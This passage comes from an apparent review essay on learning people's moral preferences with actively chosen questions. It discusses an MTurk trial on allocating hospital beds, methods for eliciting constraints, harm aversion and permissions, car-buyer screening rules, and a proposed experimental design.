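*Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) instead constructs questions that are both informative and likely to get a confident answer. It tests this approach on synthetic preferences, text summaries and robot tuning, but not on moral questions.

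### A trial with people

In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) compared actively chosen questions with random ones by asking people about a moral problem. They asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, how hospitals should allocate critical-care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic. The alternatives were 25 policies whose results the researchers had simulated with British data. For each policy, participants saw the number of life-years it would save, the overall chance of survival, and the chances of surviving and of getting a bed in each of six age groups.

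Their method differs from both methods that Keswani and colleagues tested because it aims to recommend a good policy, not to learn the weights for their own sake. At each stage, it keeps every set of linear weights that is compatible with the answers so far, allowing for some inconsistency. A policy's guaranteed score is its lowest score under any of those weights. For each possible question, the program calculates the highest guaranteed score that any policy would have after the least helpful answer. It then asks the question for which this score is highest.

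Each participant answered ten questions chosen this way and ten random ones. About half answered the random questions first, and everyone did three short puzzles between the two sets to take their minds off their earlier answers. The program then recommended one policy based on each set, and participants said which policy they preferred without being told which set had produced which.

After removing careless or suspicious responses, the researchers had 193 participants. About a fifth were indifferent between the recommended policies, in some cases because both sets of questions had led to the same one. Of the other 155, 94 preferred the policy from the active questions and 61 preferred the one from the random questions. A split this uneven would be unlikely if participants had picked at random (p < 0.01). Johnston and colleagues describe this as outperforming random questions by 21%, because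 the difference of 33 participants is 21% of 155. The experiment didn't test how accurately the method predicts people's answers, so the 21% isn't an improvement in predictive accuracy.

This is good evidence that ten well-chosen questions can lead to a policy that people like better. Each person judged both recommendations, so differences between people can't explain the result. But the researchers chose both policies by their guaranteed scores, which the active questions were designed to raise. Random questions might have done better if the program had estimated the most likely weights from the answers and recommended the policy with the highest expected score.

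The policies also differed only in their results for patients. Participants never had to decide whether a hospital may break a promise or harm one person to help another, so linear weights were more likely to fit their answers than they would be on questions about constraints. A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no other experiment that compared active and random questions on a moral issue with human participants. Johnston and colleagues' participants completed everything in a single sitting, which took six and a half minutes on average. Many of them might have given different answers a week later, and the trial can't show whether they would still have preferred the same policy.

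## Can active elicitation learn constraints, harm aversion or permissions?

Keswani and colleagues tested active questioning only on simulated people with linear or tree-based utility functions. They left other models of moral judgment for future work and named three: explicit moral constraints such as Black's, the harm-based utilities of Beckers and colleagues, and Lazar's decision theory, with its permissions to do less than the best. A brief search for work from 2025 onwards found no study that tests active questioning on any of these, though it may have missed some. We can still work out what a researcher would need to ask under each model, and research on related problems gives some idea of how well a program could choose the questions.

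### The price of a promise

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many extra life-years would justify giving A the kidney that the hospital promised to B. She assumes the answer is a whole number from 1 to 30. If each yes-or-no question halves the range, she needs at most five questions.

A respondent who would never break the promise refuses at 15 life-years, then at 23, 27 and 29, and the program settles on 30. It would settle on the same figure for someone who would break the promise for 30 life-years. If a later transfer would gain 40, the fitted model recommends breaking the promise for both respondents. The researcher gets no warning, because every answer fits the model perfectly. By contrast, when a linear model is fitted to someone who uses if-then rules, her answers eventually contradict it.

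She could ask about larger gains, perhaps from a chain of donations. Each extra question doubles the range she can cover, so twelve are enough for any whole number up to 3,000. Active questioning therefore has the same large advantage over random questions as it had with fixed weights, as long as the answers are reliable. But a refusal at 3,000 shows only that the penalty is at least that large.

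Unreliable answers increase the number of questions needed. Suppose that 15% of answers are wrong, which is close to the inconsistency that Boerstler and colleagues measured on one controversial kidney comparison. If the errors are independent, there is a 56% chance that at least one of five answers is wrong. The researcher could ask each question five times and take the majority answer, which would be wrong only 2.7% of the time. That raises the total from five questions to 25, and there is still a 13% chance that at least one of the five majority answers is wrong.

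A Bayesian program could use fewer answers, because it needn't repeat every question equally often. At this error rate, each answer carries at most 0.39 bits of information, and picking one number out of thirty takes 4.9 bits, so even the best method needs about 13 answers to be nearly sure. But real errors may not be independent, since people may remember an earlier mistake and repeat it, so the researcher should spread the repeats over several days.

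The program could also allow for an absolute constraint, one the respondent would never break. Suppose it starts by giving this a 20% probability. If the constraint isn't absolute, the program assumes that her penalty lies between 1 and 10,000 life-years, with equal probability for each tenfold range. A refusal at 30 life-years raises the probability of an absolute constraint to 28%, and a refusal at 3,000 raises it to 66%. But if the program had allowed for penalties of up to a billion life-years, the refusal at 3,000 would raise it to only 29%. The respondent's answers are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the researcher assumed about penalties larger than those tested.

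For many purposes she doesn't need to settle this. If the program will only advise on single kidneys, she can stop after asking about the largest gain one patient could receive. The hospital should then make sure the program refers any case with a larger gain to a person, because its advice there would be a guess.

### Small risks in place of enormous benefits

Another way to study a large penalty is to make the violation less likely. Someone who maximises expected utility and assigns a penalty of 3,000 life-years to breaking a promise should accept a 1% risk of breaking it to gain more than 30 life-years. The researcher can therefore test a large penalty using the number of life-years that an ordinary transplant might gain.

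Questions about risk can also distinguish between models of a constraint that make the same predictions when outcomes are certain. The table lists models from earlier sections and how high a risk of breaking the promise each one allows.

| Model of the respondent | Gain of 15 life-years | Gain of 150 | Gain of 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite penalty of 750 | 2% | 20% | Any risk |
| Risk limit of 3%, with a penalty of 100 below it | 3% | 3% | 3% |
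| Ceiling of 100 on the value of life-years, with a penalty of 1,000 | 2.6% | 9.5% | Just under 10% |
| Lexical priority for promises | None | None | None |

The first three models are almost impossible to tell apart at a gain of 15 life-years but differ a great deal at 150. An active program that included all four models would soon move to the larger gain, whereas one that assumed a finite penalty might keep refining its estimate at 15.

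People handle small probabilities badly. If a respondent treats a 1% risk of breaking a promise as 5%, her penalty for breaking it will seem five times larger than it is. The researcher should therefore also ask some questions in which the promise would certainly be broken. If she refuses a 1% risk to gain 30 life-years but would break the promise with certainty to gain 200, no single penalty fits both answers. The first implies a penalty of at least 3,000 life-years and the second a penalty of at most 200. She may be misjudging the risk, or she may not be weighing promises by expected utility at all.

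### Saying what would have happened otherwise

An ordinary question about two treatments gives only the survival rate for each. To learn someone's aversion to harm, λ, the question must also include what would have happened to the same patients without treatment, because the harm depends on that.

Take the earlier example, in which treatment 1 kills nobody and 80 patients in 100 survive. Suppose that treatment 2 now kills only two patients who would have recovered untreated, and saves enough of the others for s patients to survive in total. With survival worth 1 and no treatment as the default, a respondent should switch to treatment 2 when

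(s − 80)/100 > λ × 2/100

If she switches at 86 survivors, her λ is 3. If the question had given only the survival rates, she would have chosen the treatment with more survivors every time, and the researcher would have learned nothing about λ from her answers.

This question also has a limit. Treatment 2 can save at most 98 patients, so anyone with a λ above 9 will refuse it however many it saves. If it killed only one patient in 1,000, the researcher could measure λ up to 199, but she still couldn't distinguish a very large λ from an absolute refusal to harm.

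She must also state the default, or respondents will supply their own. Beckers and colleagues describe a hospital that uses an automated system to look for brain tumours. The system is more accurate than doctors overall, but it misses one patient's operable tumour and the patient dies. The family compares this outcome with what a human doctor would probably have found. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with what could have happened under that policy. Two people with the same aversion to harm could disagree about this case because they compare it with different alternatives.

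One remedy is to ask about the same treatments and outcomes twice, changing only the default. In one version the guidelines recommend no treatment, and in the other they recommend treatment 1. Someone who cares only about outcomes should give the same answer both times. If her answer changes, the default matters to her, but she may be thinking about the doctor's duty to follow guidelines rather than harm. The researcher could ask separately whether anyone was harmed and what the doctor should have done.

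Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give reasons to doubt that we can skip the questions and infer harm aversion from what people or machines do. They study AI agents that maximise expected utility according to an internal causal model of the world. In one example, a medical AI chooses between treatments X and Y, and has learned exactly how well patients do on each. The hospital then wants to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two internal models fit everything the AI has done so far. Under one, X would succeed for 80% of the new patients and Y for 20%; under the other, the figures are 40% for X and 80% for Y. Because an observer can't tell which model the AI has, they can't tell which treatment it will choose.

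Bellot and colleagues show that an AI's behaviour can sometimes rule out particular decisions in a new setting, but they also say that its own view of the harm it does provably can't be inferred from behaviour alone. Their results don't directly concern human respondents, though hospital records have a similar gap because they don't show what doctors believed would have happened to each patient if treated differently. A questionnaire can at least give every respondent the same information about those alternative outcomes.

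### When both acts are allowed

A forced choice can't show that two acts are both permitted. In the earlier example of Lazar's rule, a walker can throw a drowning stranger a rope or swim out to him. She must swim if her risk of death is 6% or less. Above that, she may do either, though swimming is still better until the risk reaches 60%.

Suppose a researcher asks a respondent who accepts this rule, "Which should she do?" If the respondent answers according to which act is better, she switches from swimming to the rope when the risk of death reaches 60%. A program that fits a utility function to her answers and treats the highest-scoring act as required will then classify a walker's refusal to take a 50% risk as wrong. If the respondent answers according to what morality requires, she might switch at 6%. The program will then rank swimming below the rope at a 10% risk, even though the respondent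 thinks swimming is admirable at that risk.

The researcher needs to ask separately whether the walker may throw the rope and which act is better. Finding each boundary to the nearest percentage point takes up to seven questions, so finding both takes up to 14. The case must also state what the walker stands to lose. The usual kidney comparisons leave this out because the person choosing gives up nothing.

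A "can't decide" button can't replace an "either is allowed" answer, because someone can be completely sure that both acts are allowed. In Flanigan and Si's model, people are undecided when the reasons on each side are nearly balanced or when little is at stake. At a 10% risk, swimming scores 80 and the rope scores 30, which is far from balanced. A program that recorded "either is allowed" as indecision would move the two scores much too close together. For similar reasons, "neither is allowed" should be a possible answer when the hospital has promised the same kidney to two patients.

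People seem willing to use extra answer options. Flanigan and Si cite a 2021 study by McElfresh and colleagues in which participants comparing kidney patients often chose an indecision option when offered one. They also cite experiments on sacrificial dilemmas in which many participants reported feeling conflicted. Neither result shows that people can reliably distinguish "I can't decide" from "both are fine", so a researcher would have to test that wording first.

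Forcing a choice can also make an ordinary priority look like a constraint. In one of Flanigan and Si's simulations, people who were torn between two patients decided by their most important feature on which the patients clearly differed. The program gave their top feature too much weight in 38 of 40 runs. On average it added 0.13, on a scale where all the weights sum to 1. Someone who decides by dependents only when she is torn could appear to put dependents before almost everything else.

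### Rules that no single case reveals

Some moral views concern the whole pattern of decisions. A person might think the hospital may run a 2% risk of breaking a promise, but only if its total risk for the year stays below 3%. Whether she would allow a particular transfer depends on which other transfers the hospital makes, and questions about two patients don't normally include that information.

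Flanigan and Si prove that such comparisons cannot reveal certain views of this kind. In one of their examples, a decision rule must give something to one of two people in each of two equally likely situations. Suppose one is the respondent's relative and the other is a stranger. She cares mainly about equality, so she wants each of them to benefit in one situation, but she slightly prefers her relative. When a researcher asks about one situation alone, the more equal choice depends on who benefits in the other. Those two possibilities cancel out, so her answer reflects only her slight preference for her relative. The program then learns to favour the relative in both situations.

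If equality has 90% of the weight and family 10%, this rule loses 0.85 points compared with the best one, while the worst possible rule loses 0.90. Asking more or better questions of the same kind won't help, because the proof covers every comparison within a single situation.

Their proof assumes that a respondent who doesn't know what will happen in the other situations treats them in a balanced way. A real person might instead guess or ask what will happen. Even so, a researcher who suspects that respondents hold a view like this should describe whole policies, or state what else the hospital has done this year. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe their priorities first and using those descriptions to interpret their comparisons, but haven't tested this on people.

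### How car buyers rule things out

The closest evidence from human respondents comes from marketing. Many car shoppers discard any car that lacks a feature they insist on, such as a hybrid engine, and consider only the rest. This works like a filter on forbidden acts. In *Active Machine Learning for Consideration Heuristics*, Dzyabura and Hauser (2011) built what they believed was the first program to learn such rules with actively chosen questions.

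Their survey described cars by 53 feature levels, including 21 brands and nine body types. Each level could be acceptable or unacceptable, which gives 2⁵³, or about 9 quadrillion, possible rules. The program couldn't store a probability for every rule, so it stored the probability that each of the 53 levels was acceptable. After each answer, it updated these probabilities and looked for the car where an answer of "consider" or "would not consider" should most reduce the remaining uncertainty. To keep the wait under a second on the computers of the time, it checked only the 1,000 cars whose answers were hardest to predict.

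The survey begins by asking the respondent to put together a car she would consider. This is useful because a yes shows that every feature of the car is acceptable, while a no shows only that at least one isn't. The same would be true of moral questions. If someone says a hospital may carry out a plan, she has accepted everything about it, but if she objects, the researcher still has to find out why.

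They first tried the program on 1,000 simulated shoppers, using a smaller problem with 16 feature levels. The table shows how many questions each method needed to learn as much as a standard fixed set of 32.

| Simulated condition | Active questions | Random questions |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 9 | 40 |
| Errors in the answers | 11 | 38 |
| Poor starting assumptions | 6 | 42 |

These figures exclude the opening question, which also gives the active method an advantage. Thirteen active questions were enough to identify a shopper's rule when there were no errors, but removed only about 56% of the uncertainty when there were.

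In the test on real people, 872 respondents who planned to buy a car each answered 29 questions. On average, the program chose half of the questions, and the other half showed popular cars picked at random in proportion to their sales. After an unrelated task, respondents judged another 29 cars, and the researchers checked how well each set of answers predicted these judgments. Lower scores are better, and random predictions scored 0.562.

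| Questions used | Fitted as screening rules | Fitted as added-up weights |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 0.475 | 0.537 |
| Popular cars | 0.512 | 0.512 |

Active questions gave Dzyabura and Hauser the best predictions when they fitted screening rules and the worst when they fitted weights. They report that both differences between the two sets of questions are statistically significant. This result, which comes from real answers, is an example of the problem Keswani and colleagues mention, in which questions chosen for one kind of model provide poor evidence for fitting another.

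According to Dzyabura and Hauser, weights could have reproduced the screening rules only if some were about a quadrillion times larger than others, and no realistic fit would produce that.

The form of the question carries over well to morality, since "would you consider this car?" resembles "may the hospital do this?" But shoppers use these rules partly to save effort, and someone who never looks at cheap cars might happily buy an excellent one if she knew about it. A person with a moral constraint should still refuse after thinking the case through. The program also learned only which features people rejected. It never asked how large a benefit would change their minds, so it couldn't have found a threshold constraint.

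Yes-or-no answers about single cars also can't reveal lexical priority because, as Dzyabura and Hauser point out, they don't distinguish someone who screens out unacceptable features from someone who goes through features in order of importance. To learn the order, the researcher has to offer choices in which the features conflict. Five duties have 120 possible orders, and a good sequence of pairwise questions finds the right one in at most seven questions. Random pairs would take about nine on average, out of only ten possible pairs. For ten duties, a good sequence takes at most 22 questions, while random pairs take an average of 41. Active questioning therefore helps much more when there are many duties to rank. If the order depends on the situation, however, the researcher may have to find a new order for each kind of situation.

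### A study that would test this directly

A direct test would need human participants, moral cases with real constraints, and two ways of choosing questions. The design below borrows from the experiments on car buyers and hospital policies, with numbers that seem feasible.

The study would have separate groups for constraints, harm and permissions. Everyone would answer 25 random questions and 25 active ones, in two sessions a week apart. Half would start with the random questions and half with the active ones. In each group, a program that assumes linear weights would choose the active questions for half the participants, and a program with a wider hypothesis class would choose them for the rest. For constraints, the wider class would include finite penalties, risk limits, ceilings and an absolute "never". Keswani and colleagues suggest widening the class, for instance by combining linear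 functions with decision trees, but warn that this makes it harder to choose questions efficiently. The rule-based models of Cousins and colleagues would also be useful because they allow thresholds and choices based on one prominent feature, though so far they have learned only from fixed sets of answers.

Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should test both programs on simulated people whose constraints they know. If the wider program can't recover an absolute constraint from a simulated person who makes no mistakes, there is no point in trying it on real people, because they will make some.

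Each participant would also judge 30 further cases that neither program had used. Some should have much higher stakes than the earlier questions. For example, if the programs asked about gains of up to 300 life-years, the final cases could go up to 3,000. Participants would say both whether each act is allowed and which act is better, so that the researchers could identify permissions.

Overall accuracy would be a poor way to score the predictions. Dzyabura and Hauser note that if someone rejects 80% of the cars she sees, a model that always predicts rejection will be right 80% of the time without having learned anything. The researchers should count separately how often a model wrongly predicts that a person allows an action and how often it wrongly predicts that she forbids one. For a constraint against killing, the first mistake is usually far worse.

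If the gap in accuracy between active and random questions varies across people with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, about 90 people are enough for an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of three points. Two programs and three kinds of moral view, with 90 people for each combination, would require 540 participants. Johnston and colleagues had 193 in their trial on hospital beds, so this study would be larger but still realistic.

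The researchers should also ask participants to state their views in words. Asking people what they find unacceptable has a mixed record, because shoppers often later choose products with features they had ruled out. Dzyabura and Hauser mention a more promising approach, in which people write an email to a friend who will shop for them. Participants could write instructions for a hospital manager who has to act when they can't be reached. If someone writes "never break a promise to a patient" and then accepts breaking one in exchange for 3,000 life-years, the researchers can show her both answers and ask which one she wants the manager to follow.
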